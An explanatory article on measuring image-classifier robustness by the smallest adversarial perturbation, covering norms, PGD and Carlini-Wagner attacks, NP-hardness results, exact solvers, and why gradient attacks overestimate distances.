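# Measuring robustness by the smallest adversarial perturbation, and why gradient attacks need tuning and good starting points

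## What the smallest adversarial perturbation measures

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to classify an input correctly even after someone has altered it slightly to make the classifier fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the alterations can be too faint for a person to notice. For one model and one image, a natural measure of robustness is the size of the smallest change that makes the model err. Nobody has a practical way to compute this size exactly for a large neural network, so researchers estimate it with attacks, which are algorithms that search for changes that cause an error and return the smallest one they find. A poor search can miss smaller changes, making the model look more robust than it is.

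Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for such altered inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, they found that deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. Random testing is therefore no substitute for a deliberate search. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

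### Logits and norms

A classifier takes an image x, which is a list of d pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one score per class. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax usually turns them into probabilities afterwards, but it keeps their order, so the class with the highest logit is the prediction either way. Write f_j(x) for the logit of class j, and y for the true class. The margin loss is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit:

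L(x, y) = f_y(x) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x)

The margin loss L(x, y) for an image x with true class y is negative exactly when the classifier errs. The decision boundary consists of the inputs at which the predicted class changes, and the margin loss is zero on the edge of the true class's region. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, and x + δ is an adversarial example if δ is small and L(x + δ, y) is negative.

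The literature uses four measures of a perturbation's size. The table shows each one for two changes to a greyscale image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The first shifts every pixel by 0.1, and the second flips a single pixel from black to white.

| Norm | What it counts | All pixels shifted by 0.1 | One pixel flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many pixels changed | 784 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 78.4 | 1 |
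| ℓ2 | the Euclidean length (root of the summed squares) | 2.8 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | the largest change to any one pixel | 0.1 | 1 |

In ℓ∞ the faint veil over the whole image is ten times smaller than the single speck. In ℓ0 it is 784 times larger. A perturbation size therefore means nothing until one knows the norm. (Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm at all, because doubling a perturbation leaves the count where it was. It also needs a convention for colour: Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs.)

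Distance metrics don't match human perception very well. Carlini and Wagner grant that none captures it perfectly, and Carlini and colleagues call the restriction to norm-bounded changes highly limited as a model of real threats. They argue that the restriction nevertheless makes the problem precise, and that a model which fails against tiny norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That seems right, but a model may still misclassify a rotated image even if its smallest adversarial perturbation in ℓ2 is large.

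### Two ways to pose the search

The minimum-norm problem, in the form that Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, give it, is:

minimise ‖δ‖_p subject to L(x + δ, y) < 0 and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

The condition on L requires the model to make an error, which can be any wrong label, and the other condition keeps the result a valid image. If the model already misclassifies the clean image, the solution is δ = 0. Szegedy and colleagues posed this problem in 2013 for the ℓ2 norm, except that the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and they noted that solving it exactly is hard in general. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) allowed any wrong label and defined the size of the solution as the robustness of the classifier at x. An algorithm that searches for this smallest perturbation is called a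 minimum-norm attack.

A fixed-budget attack works with a perturbation size set beforehand, the perturbation budget ε, and searches for an error inside it:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

The loss here is a quantity that rises as the model does worse on the image. It is often the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class.

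This version goes back to *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published in 2013). Their case was malware hidden in PDF files. A detector gives each file a score g, positive for malicious, and the attacker makes g as low as possible while staying within a maximum distance of the original file. Biggio and colleagues considered stopping as soon as the file crosses the decision boundary, but rejected this because a defender could thwart such a file by shifting the detection threshold a little, so an attacker does better with a file that the detector confidently misclassifies.

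That is a good reason if the aim is to simulate an attacker, but a much weaker one if the aim is to measure a model, because then we want to know where the boundary is. Pintor and colleagues, who call fixed-budget attacks "maximum-confidence attacks", prefer to evaluate models with minimum-norm attacks for practical reasons, which the robustness curve below shows.

The standard fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it both to attack networks and to train them. For the ℓ∞ norm, PGD works as follows.

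1. Start from the clean image or, as Mądry and colleagues did in their experiments, from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and it gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a slight change raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in its direction. Only the sign of the gradient matters here, not its size.
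4. Project the result back into the permitted region. A pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest permitted value, and anything below 0 or above 1 goes to the nearer end of the scale.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the steps run out, or until the model errs.

If the gradient stays positive, a pixel with value 0.50, a budget of 0.03 and a step of 0.01 goes to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and the projection then keeps it at 0.53. The "descent" in PGD is on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the clean image. The algorithm of Biggio and colleagues already had the same basic structure as PGD, with a gradient step of fixed length followed by a projection whenever the point left the permitted region.

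An error exists within the budget ε exactly when the smallest perturbation is no larger than ε (ties on the boundary aside). A fixed-budget attack can therefore also estimate the size of the smallest perturbation. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) does this by binary search, trying a smaller ε if the attack succeeds and a larger one if it fails. This requires running the attack again for every ε tried.

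### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, the minimum-norm problem has a closed-form solution, which several attacks on neural networks reuse at every step.

Suppose there are two classes and one score, w·x + b, which is positive for the true class. Call its value at the input the margin m, and leave the pixel limits aside for now. To reach the boundary, δ has to lower the score by the whole margin, so w·δ = −m. Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can achieve:

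|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The ℓq norm in this inequality is the dual of the ℓp norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other. The inequality implies that ‖δ‖_p is at least m/‖w‖_q, and some δ always attains that value, so the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights.

With weights (3, 4) and a margin of 10:

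- In ℓ2 the dual norm is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the distance is 2. The best perturbation is (−1.2, −1.6), straight against the weights.
- In ℓ∞ the dual norm is 3 + 4 = 7 and the distance is about 1.43. Both coordinates move by the full amount, since moving both costs no more than moving one. The sign step in PGD follows the same logic.
- In ℓ1 the dual norm is the larger weight, 4, and the distance is 2.5. The whole change goes into the second coordinate, where each unit has the most effect.

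For an image with 784 pixels, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and the same margin of 10, the ℓ∞ distance is 10/784, or about 0.013. That is roughly three of the 255 steps between black and white, which is invisible in each pixel but adds up to 10 across all 784. The ℓ1 distance is still 10, equivalent to flipping ten pixels completely.

The formula also shows why a confident model need not be robust. Multiplying all the weights and b by ten makes the margin ten times larger but leaves the distance unchanged. With more than two classes, the gap between logits alone doesn't determine the distance either. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the distance to each rival class separately, dividing the gap between the two logits by the norm of the difference between the two classes' weights, and keep the smallest distance. The nearest rival need not be the class with the second-highest logit.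 A rival that trails by 1 with a weight difference of norm 0.5 is at distance 2, while one that trails by 3 with a weight difference of norm 3 is at distance 1.

Pixel limits can only increase these distances, because they rule out some perturbations. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, account for the limits exactly when projecting a point onto a linear boundary, which takes about as much computation as sorting the pixels. For a neural network, they replace the weights with gradients. The logit gap divided by the dual norm of the difference between the two gradients is then the distance to the boundary of a linear approximation around the current point. The network's real boundary curves away from this linear boundary, and the minimum-norm problem becomes non-convex.

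### From distances to a robustness curve

One distance describes one image. To describe a model, researchers most often report its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An input survives a budget of ε precisely when its smallest perturbation is larger than ε. Hence the formula in Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, in words:

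robust accuracy at ε = (number of inputs whose smallest perturbation is larger than ε) / (number of inputs)

Plotted against ε, this gives the robustness curve. At ε = 0 it starts at the ordinary accuracy on clean images.

Suppose a test set has five images, with distances 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.2. At ε = 0.5 only the last two are robust, so robust accuracy is 40%. It is 80% at ε = 0.2, 20% at ε = 1, and zero from ε = 1.2 onwards. Once the five distances are known, we can plot the whole curve by counting, without running another attack. Pintor and colleagues and Croce and Hein claim this practical advantage for minimum-norm attacks over PGD, which has to be run again for each ε.

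If the attack does badly on a single image and returns 0.6 where the true distance is 0.4, robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 rises from 40% to 60%, although the model hasn't changed. Someone who evaluated the same model at ε = 0.3 or ε = 0.65 would see no error, because the mistake raises the curve only between 0.4 and 0.6. This is part of the reason for the dispute over reporting a single budget. The mistake also raises two of the common summaries that Carlini and colleagues list. The mean distance goes from 0.54 to 0.58, and the median from 0.4 to 0.6.

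### Why the error runs one way

The mistake in the example had to be an overestimate. A successful attack produces an image that the model gets wrong, whose distance from the original can be checked. That distance is an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation, so no attack can return a distance that is too small unless there is a bug, such as pixel values outside the valid range. A failed attack gives no bound. The estimated robustness curve therefore lies on or above the true one, and running more attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation found for each image can lower it but not raise it.

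Different attacks on the same network can give very different upper bounds on the smallest adversarial perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the average size of the perturbation relative to the image, in ℓ2, for a small network trained on handwritten digits. Their own attack gave 0.20, the method of Szegedy and colleagues 0.25, and the fast gradient sign method 1.0. The last figure is somewhat unfair, since they ran that method with one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. But that doesn't explain the gap between 0.20 and 0.25, and even 0.20 is only the lowest of the three upper bounds.

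Published robust accuracies tend to fall when models are evaluated again. Pintor and colleagues list four models with both the robust accuracy originally claimed and the best evaluation known in 2021, at the same budget. The figures fell from 89.6% to 88.0%, from 44.7% to 44.0%, from 62.5% to 59.5% and from 67.9% to 66.4%. These are small corrections to models that had held up well. Because such errors are not equally large for every model, they can also distort comparisons. An attack can work well on one network and badly on another, which then looks like the more robust of the two.

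A verifier is a program that proves no adversarial example exists within some radius, which gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest one. An attack gives an upper bound, and when the two bounds are equal, the distance is known exactly. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used formal verification in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* to construct adversarial examples with a proof that none closer exists, but exact methods do not scale to large networks.

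## Why the smallest perturbation is hard to find

For a linear classifier with two classes, a single division gives the distance to the decision boundary. No such formula exists for neural networks in general, so an attack has to rely on the scores and gradients at the points it has visited, which can be useless or misleading.

### A constraint without a slope

Misclassification is a yes-or-no condition. We can represent it with a step function that equals 1 for every image the model classifies correctly and 0 for every image it gets wrong. This function is flat on both sides of the decision boundary and drops abruptly at the boundary. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so the gradient at a correctly classified image doesn't show which pixels to change.

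The margin loss usually removes this difficulty because it has a slope, though some models have useless gradients here too, a property called gradient masking. The margin loss is negative for exactly the misclassified images, so using it doesn't change the solutions of the minimum-norm problem. Cross-entropy, however, can be the same for a correctly classified image and a misclassified one. If the true class has probability 0.4, the image is classified correctly when two other classes have 0.3 each, but misclassified when a single other class has 0.6.

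The smallest perturbation is hard to find because the margin loss isn't convex. In a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are convex, and so is the set of valid images, but the set of misclassified images usually isn't, since it can lie on several sides of the original. Pintor and colleagues point out that the problem can then have several local optima, which are perturbations that no small change can improve, although a smaller one may exist elsewhere.

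A single unit of a network can cause this. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common building block, computes max(0, z). It passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose that only one pixel matters, that t is the change to it, and that the margin loss is

L(t) = 1 + t − 3·max(0, t − 0.2)

At t = 0 the loss is 1 and decreases to the left, so a gradient attack lowers t until it reaches the boundary at t = −1, and returns a perturbation of size 1. A smaller perturbation, of size 0.8, exists to the right, but the attack misses it because the loss first rises in that direction. It reaches 1.2 at t = 0.2, where the ReLU switches on, and then falls to zero at t = 0.8.

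Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is linear, and it is easy to find the smallest perturbation that produces a given wrong class. The full search is hard because n units can have up to 2^n on/off combinations, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

### Two rival classes

Competition between wrong classes creates local optima even if all the logits are linear. For example, suppose an input has two coordinates, starts at the origin and has no pixel limits. The true class's logit exceeds class A's by 1 − 0.5·x1 and class B's by 1.5 − 3·x2. The margin loss is the smaller of these two margins.

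| Point (x1, x2) | Margin over A | Margin over B | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At the origin, A is the stronger rival, so the gradient of the margin loss is (−0.5, 0). The attack therefore raises x1 and leaves x2 unchanged. It reaches A's boundary at (2, 0) and returns a distance of 2, although B's boundary is only a quarter as far away, at (0, 0.5).

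The point (2, 0) is a local optimum. Within a distance of 0.5 from it, x2 stays below 0.5 and the true class still beats B. Any error there must therefore favour A, which requires x1 to be larger than 2, and every such point is more than 2 from the origin.

More steps don't help either, because the second component of the gradient is zero everywhere on the path, so x2 is still 0 after ten thousand steps. Smaller steps only locate the wrong answer more precisely. B would affect the attack only if x2 rose above (1 + x1)/6, which is about 0.17 next to the origin and 0.5 at the point where the attack stops. A different starting point could put x2 above that threshold, and so could a targeted run, which moves the input towards one chosen wrong class.

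The trap also depends on the loss. Cross-entropy depends on both rival classes, so a step along its gradient would change x2 as well. Dividing each margin by its slope directly gives the two distances, 2 and 0.5, but this is exact only because the logits are linear.

### Size against error

Far from the boundary, an attack only has to lower the margin loss. Near the boundary it also has to keep the perturbation small, and the two aims conflict. For the earlier linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and margin 10, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation is (−1.2, −1.6), which has size 2. An attack might instead reach the boundary at (−3.33, 0). From there, a step of 0.1 back towards the original input shortens the perturbation by 0.1 but raises the score by 0.3, so the input is classified correctly again. A step of 0.1 directly against the weights lowers the score by 0.5 but lengthens the perturbation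 by about 0.06. To reach the smallest perturbation, the attack has to move 2.67 units along the boundary, and steps of the same length shorten the perturbation less and less as it gets closer.

A network's boundary is curved, so moving along it in a straight line soon leads off it. Pintor and colleagues say this makes their attack oscillate across the boundary, so they shrink the steps over time to make it converge. It converges where the gradient of the norm and the gradient of the loss point in opposite directions. In the two-class example, this holds at both (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), so meeting the condition doesn't show whether the attack has found the good solution or the bad one.

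### Pixel limits and pixel counts

Pixel limits are convex, so in a convex problem they would increase the distances without making the smallest perturbation harder to find. In the earlier example with 784 weights of ±1, the ℓ∞ distance doubles from 0.013 to 0.026 if half of the pixels are already black or white and cannot move in the required direction, because the other half must then change twice as much.

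Pixel limits and local optima together can keep an attack from finding any adversarial example. Suppose the two coordinates of the two-class example are pixels that both start black. The margin loss still makes the attack raise x1, but x1 can't go above 1. The true class still leads A by 0.5 at that point, so the attack stops, although changing the second pixel to a medium grey is enough to reach B's boundary.

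The ℓ0 norm adds another difficulty because, like the step function for misclassification, it has no useful gradient. It counts changed pixels, so a pixel adds 1 whether it changes slightly or a lot. An attack must therefore choose which pixels to change, and an image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs and about 2.4 trillion sets of five. The choice is easy for a two-class linear classifier, because the attack can rank the pixels by how much each can lower the score and change the highest-ranked ones first. In a network, the effect of one pixel depends on which others have changed, so this ranking is unreliable.

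### What the hardness theorems prove

A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and if a quick method for solving the problem would also give a quick method for every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-complete problem, and the usual assumption, written P ≠ NP, is that none exists.

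Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input to a given ReLU network satisfies a list of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. For example, one might ask whether some image within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 of a given image gets at least as high a score for "4" as for "9". Checking a proposed image takes one forward pass.

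To show that finding one is hard, Katz and colleagues turn logical formulas into networks. In the 3-SAT problem, one has to make a set of variables true or false such that every clause in a list holds, where each clause has the form "q1 or q2 or q3". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU evaluates a clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 otherwise. Extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The sum over all clauses equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause holds, so a program that could always decide quickly whether some input produces this sum would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

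This theorem is about linear conditions in general. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that the corresponding problem for attacks is also NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a ReLU classifier gives any input within ℓ∞ distance ε of an input x a different class from x. They extend the result to other norms, including ℓ1 and ℓ2, and to targeted attacks. Their theorem assumes inputs of fixed size and precision, which ordinary image formats satisfy.

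Even approximating the smallest perturbation is hard, at least for the ℓ1 norm. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it within a factor of (1 − o(1))·ln n for ReLU networks with n neurons, where o(1) vanishes as n grows. For scale, ln n is about 9.2 for 10,000 neurons, but the theorem is about growing n and doesn't fix a factor for any particular size.

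The proof starts from the set-cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets that together contain every element of a collection. In the simplest version, the network has one on-off input per set and one hidden neuron per element. The smallest number of inputs that must be switched on to change the output is then the size of the smallest cover. The theorem applies only to ℓ1, so it leaves open whether a good approximation is possible in ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

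These theorems are about worst cases, so they don't show that attacks do badly on the networks people train. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm fails on some network and input, but the proofs build such networks from logical formulas, and Marro and Lombardi say they chose theirs without considering how likely they are to arise in natural settings. An algorithm could fail on these networks and still find the smallest perturbation for every image and network in practical use. The results of Katz and colleagues and of Marro and Lombardi also concern exact answers, but an attack that overestimates each distance by 2% would be adequate for most measurements.

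Katz and colleagues' own solver takes exponential time in the worst case, yet it proved several properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. It succeeded partly because it could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search. The theorems also don't show that attacks do well, so researchers have compared attacks with exact solutions on networks small enough to solve exactly.

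### How an exact solver works

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, translate the network into linear inequalities with on-off variables. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u, its output v satisfies

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·a, v ≤ z − l·(1 − a), with a = 0 or 1

Setting a = 0 forces v to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces v to equal z. A solver searches through the values of a and rules out whole groups of combinations at once. A ReLU whose input provably stays on one side of zero needs no on-off variable.

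The solving time therefore depends less on the size of the network than on the number of ReLUs whose state is uncertain. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks that each had 4,804 ReLUs but were trained differently, using MNIST handwritten digits and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The network with an average of 121 uncertain ReLUs per image took 3.5 seconds, while the one with 546 took 136 seconds. Most ReLUs can't change state when the budget is small, so the solver could handle a network with 107,496 units, timing out on only 0.31% of the images.

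The smallest perturbation is harder to compute because the search is not limited to a small budget from the start. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) reports that the ℓ1 version of the problem was manageable only for the smaller of its MNIST networks.

### How far attacks are from the optimum

In a 2017 paper on provably minimal adversarial examples, Carlini and colleagues tested the Carlini and Wagner attack, which minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a loss. Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons and about 20,000 weights. They took ten images and targeted all nine wrong labels for each, giving 90 cases per network and norm. Starting from the attack's result, they used Reluplex to search for the smallest perturbation to within 0.001.

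In ℓ∞, the solver finished 38 of the 90 cases for the normally trained network. In these cases, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true smallest distance averaged 0.038. For a network trained on adversarial examples, the solver finished 81 cases, and the averages were 0.211 for the attack and 0.193 for the true smallest distance. In both groups, the exact solution improved on the attack by 11.6% on average. In ℓ1, the improvement was 6.3% over 64 finished cases for the adversarially trained network. Only six cases finished for the normally trained network, which is too few to conclude anything.

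In many cases the error was much larger than average, with the true distance 30% or 40% below the attack's. For one image of a 9, the exact solutions were between 21% and 47% better than the attack's, depending on the target label. Carlini and colleagues traced these gaps to local minima. For most targets, gradient descent had at first moved away from the best solution. When they started gradient descent a small step from the original image towards the known optimum, it found that optimum, but random steps made little difference. All of these runs were targeted, so the local minima came from the shape of the network's own function, not from competition between wrong classes as in the example with A and B.

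Weng and colleagues found a similar range with the same attack on even smaller MNIST networks, using 100 images with random target labels. With two layers of 20 neurons, the attack's average ℓ∞ distance was 0.0806, 4% above the exact minimum average of 0.0777. With three layers, it was 0.0811, 19% above the exact 0.0682. Two networks are too few to establish that the extra layer caused the larger error, but they show that the error can differ a lot between similar models.

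Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison, training nine networks on MNIST and nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each network had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. They ran seven attacks, including PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, on roughly 2,300 images per dataset and kept the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that any of them found. They then computed the exact distance with Tjeng and colleagues' solver. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours.

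The pool's average distance was 4.1% too high on MNIST and 2.2% too high on CIFAR-10. The excess was smaller than one of the 255 steps between black and white for 80% of the MNIST images and 98% of the CIFAR-10 images. A configuration of the same attacks that needed less computation, running in about eight hours on one desktop computer, had similar average excesses of 4.7% and 2.0%. The errors were also regular enough that a straight line fitted to the attack distances predicted the exact distances almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99.

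That is encouraging, but it is the combined result of seven methods, so we can infer little about any one of them. Marro and Lombardi also had to leave out cases where the solver didn't reach a proven optimum, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10. If attacks also tend to do worse on those cases, the averages are too favourable. The networks were weak classifiers too. Even with standard training, those for CIFAR-10 classified only 48% to 56% of clean images correctly.

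Tjeng and colleagues instead compared PGD with exact answers at fixed budgets. The table shows four MNIST networks with the same 4,804-ReLU architecture, each trained and tested at its own ℓ∞ budget. The error rates include images that the network gets wrong without any attack. The last column, calculated from the others, excludes these images and gives the share of the remaining vulnerable images that PGD missed.

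| Budget | Error on clean images | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At the largest budget, PGD gives a robust accuracy of about 61%, but the true figure is 51%. The images on which PGD missed an existing adversarial example were concentrated among those whose smallest perturbation is only slightly below the budget. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to PGD's random starting point. PGD succeeds only if the gradient leads from that point to an error, and there are probably few such points when the nearest error lies just inside the budget. They warn that someone could train a network to have many adversarial examples just inside the budget, so that it looks robust to PGD but isn't. Their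 analysis uses a single random start per image, so it probably understates how well PGD can perform.

For larger networks, researchers can usually show only that the smallest adversarial perturbation lies between a certified lower bound and the distance an attack finds, and this range is wide. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared the two on ten MNIST images and found lower bounds 1.5 to 5 times smaller than PGD's distances for networks with normal or adversarial training. A loose lower bound can account for nearly all of such a gap. In Weng and colleagues' network with two layers of 20 neurons, the best ℓ∞ lower bound was 0.032, the exact distance 0.078 and the attack's distance 0.081. For two layers of 1,024 neurons, they report a lower bound of 0.034 and an attack distance of 0.129, but computing the exact distance was infeasible,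 so nobody could tell which figure was closer to it.

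## Attacks that trade perturbation size against misclassification

The oldest way to handle the conflict between a small perturbation and a misclassification is to put both into one sum and minimise it:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · loss(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

The loss is high while the model classifies the image correctly and low once it misclassifies it. If the penalty weight c is too small, the sum is lowest where the image has hardly changed and the model is still correct. If c is too large, the attack causes an error but does little to keep the perturbation small. The attacks below differ mainly in how they handle this weight.

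### L-BFGS

Szegedy and colleagues used this approach in 2013, with cross-entropy for a chosen wrong label as the loss. They minimised c‖δ‖ + loss, with the constant on the perturbation size rather than the loss, so a larger c gives a smaller perturbation. To keep every pixel within its limits, they used a constrained version of L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. They then used a line search to repeat the minimisation for different values of c.

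This procedure would give the exact answer for a convex loss, but it gives only an approximation for a neural network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that L-BFGS reliably finds adversarial examples but needs too much computation to run inside a training loop.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum and changed almost everything else. Their ℓ2 attack (CW) drives an image towards a target class t by minimising

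‖δ‖₂² + c · max( max_{j≠t} f_j(x + δ) − f_t(x + δ), −κ )

The loss is the amount by which the target's logit falls below the largest other logit. If the target's logit is 4 and the largest other logit is 6, the loss is 2. With κ = 0, the loss is zero once the two logits are equal, and then only the size of the perturbation matters. To accept any wrong class, the attack uses the margin loss L(x + δ, y) instead. Carlini and Wagner consider this untargeted version less computationally demanding, but often less accurate, than attacking every wrong class and keeping the closest result.

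The confidence parameter κ makes the attack continue past the decision boundary, with the loss falling until the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by κ. The resulting examples are more likely to fool a second model that the attacker can't inspect. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and found that the share of adversarial examples that also fooled the other network rose with κ, reaching nearly 100% at about κ = 20. To measure the smallest perturbation, κ should be 0, because a larger value makes the perturbation larger than misclassification requires.

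They chose this loss after trying seven on MNIST. With random target labels, it succeeded every time, with an average ℓ2 distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but with an average distance of 4.35. Three losses based on probabilities found an adversarial example in only 44% to 55% of cases.

One of the three losses was max(0.5 − p, 0), where p is the target's probability. On the way from an image to an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so p is nearly flat at first and then climbs steeply. The attack needs a huge c, about a million on average, to start moving the image, and this c is far too large once the slope increases. A loss on logits has a more even slope, so one value of c can work for a whole run.

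The pixel limits need separate treatment. Clipping each pixel after every step can disturb optimisers with momentum, which carry over part of their previous steps. CW instead optimises a new variable w for each pixel value and computes the pixel from it:

x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays between 0 and 1 whatever w is. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.98. However, the gradient is weaker near the limits. At w = 2, a small change in w moves the pixel about 14 times less than at w = 0. A completely black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so the implementation stretches the range slightly. The change of variables doesn't seem to explain the attack's strength, since simple clipping with the same loss gave an average distance of 3.41, slightly better than the 3.47 with the change of variables.

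The ℓ∞ norm needs a different size term because its gradient affects only the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, gradient descent shrinks the first change while the second may grow, then shrinks the second while the first may grow. CW therefore penalises the part of each change that exceeds a threshold τ. Once all changes are below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the previous solution.

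For ℓ0, CW runs its ℓ2 attack repeatedly. After each success, it restores the pixel that contributed least to the error and forbids further changes to it. It stops when changing the remaining pixels can no longer produce an error.

*EAD* (2017) is the ℓ1 variant. Its size term is an elastic net, a weighted sum of the ℓ1 norm and the squared ℓ2 norm. Matyasko and Chau (2021) explain in *PDPGD* that EAD handles the corners of the ℓ1 norm with the FISTA algorithm. After each gradient step, FISTA moves every pixel change towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to exactly zero. Like CW, EAD has to repeat the whole run for different values of c.

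### Why one weight cannot serve all inputs

A one-dimensional example shows how strongly the right c depends on the input. Let δ be the change along one direction, and suppose that the loss falls from 1 at the clean input to 0 at the boundary with slope g. The attack minimises

δ² + c · max(1 − gδ, 0)

The boundary is at δ = 1/g. Before the boundary, the derivative of the sum is 2δ − cg, which is zero at δ = cg/2. The attack therefore reaches the boundary only if cg/2 is at least 1/g, which means c must be at least 2/g².

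| Slope g | Distance to the boundary | Smallest c that works | Solution with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 50 | 0.05 |

If the slope is ten times smaller, the weight c must be a hundred times larger. With c = 0.5, the attack on the second input stops after 1% of the distance to the decision boundary, so the input looks robust.

Using c = 50 for both inputs would work if the attack could minimise the sum exactly, because the minimum stays at the boundary for any c above the threshold. Gradient descent, however, can overshoot the boundary. The first input's boundary is at distance 0.5. Just before it, the derivative is 1 − 100 = −99, so a plain gradient step with step size 0.01 increases the perturbation by 0.99, to about 1.49. Beyond the boundary, only δ² has a slope, and each step shrinks the perturbation by 2%. The attack needs about 54 steps to return to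 the boundary, and then it overshoots again.

In one dimension, this only wastes time, but in an image the jump can lead to a different, more distant part of the boundary. Carlini and Wagner observed that when c is large, the first steps often go wherever the loss falls fastest, regardless of distance, and the attack then ends in a worse solution. They used Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps, which limits the length of the jump but doesn't correct the balance between the two terms.

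Suitable weights also vary widely in practice. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) recorded the best c that CW found for each MNIST image. The values ranged from 2^−11 to 2^5, a factor of about 65,000, and adversarially trained models often needed higher values than normally trained ones. An attack using a single c tuned on a normally trained model would therefore tend to fail more often on an adversarially trained one, exaggerating its robustness advantage.

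### What the search costs

CW searches separately for each input to find the smallest c that still produces an adversarial example. It lowers c after a run that succeeds and raises c after one that fails. Carlini and Wagner compared the distances found this way with the best result from any c they tried. The distance was within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%. The comparison doesn't account for adversarial examples that the attack misses at every c.

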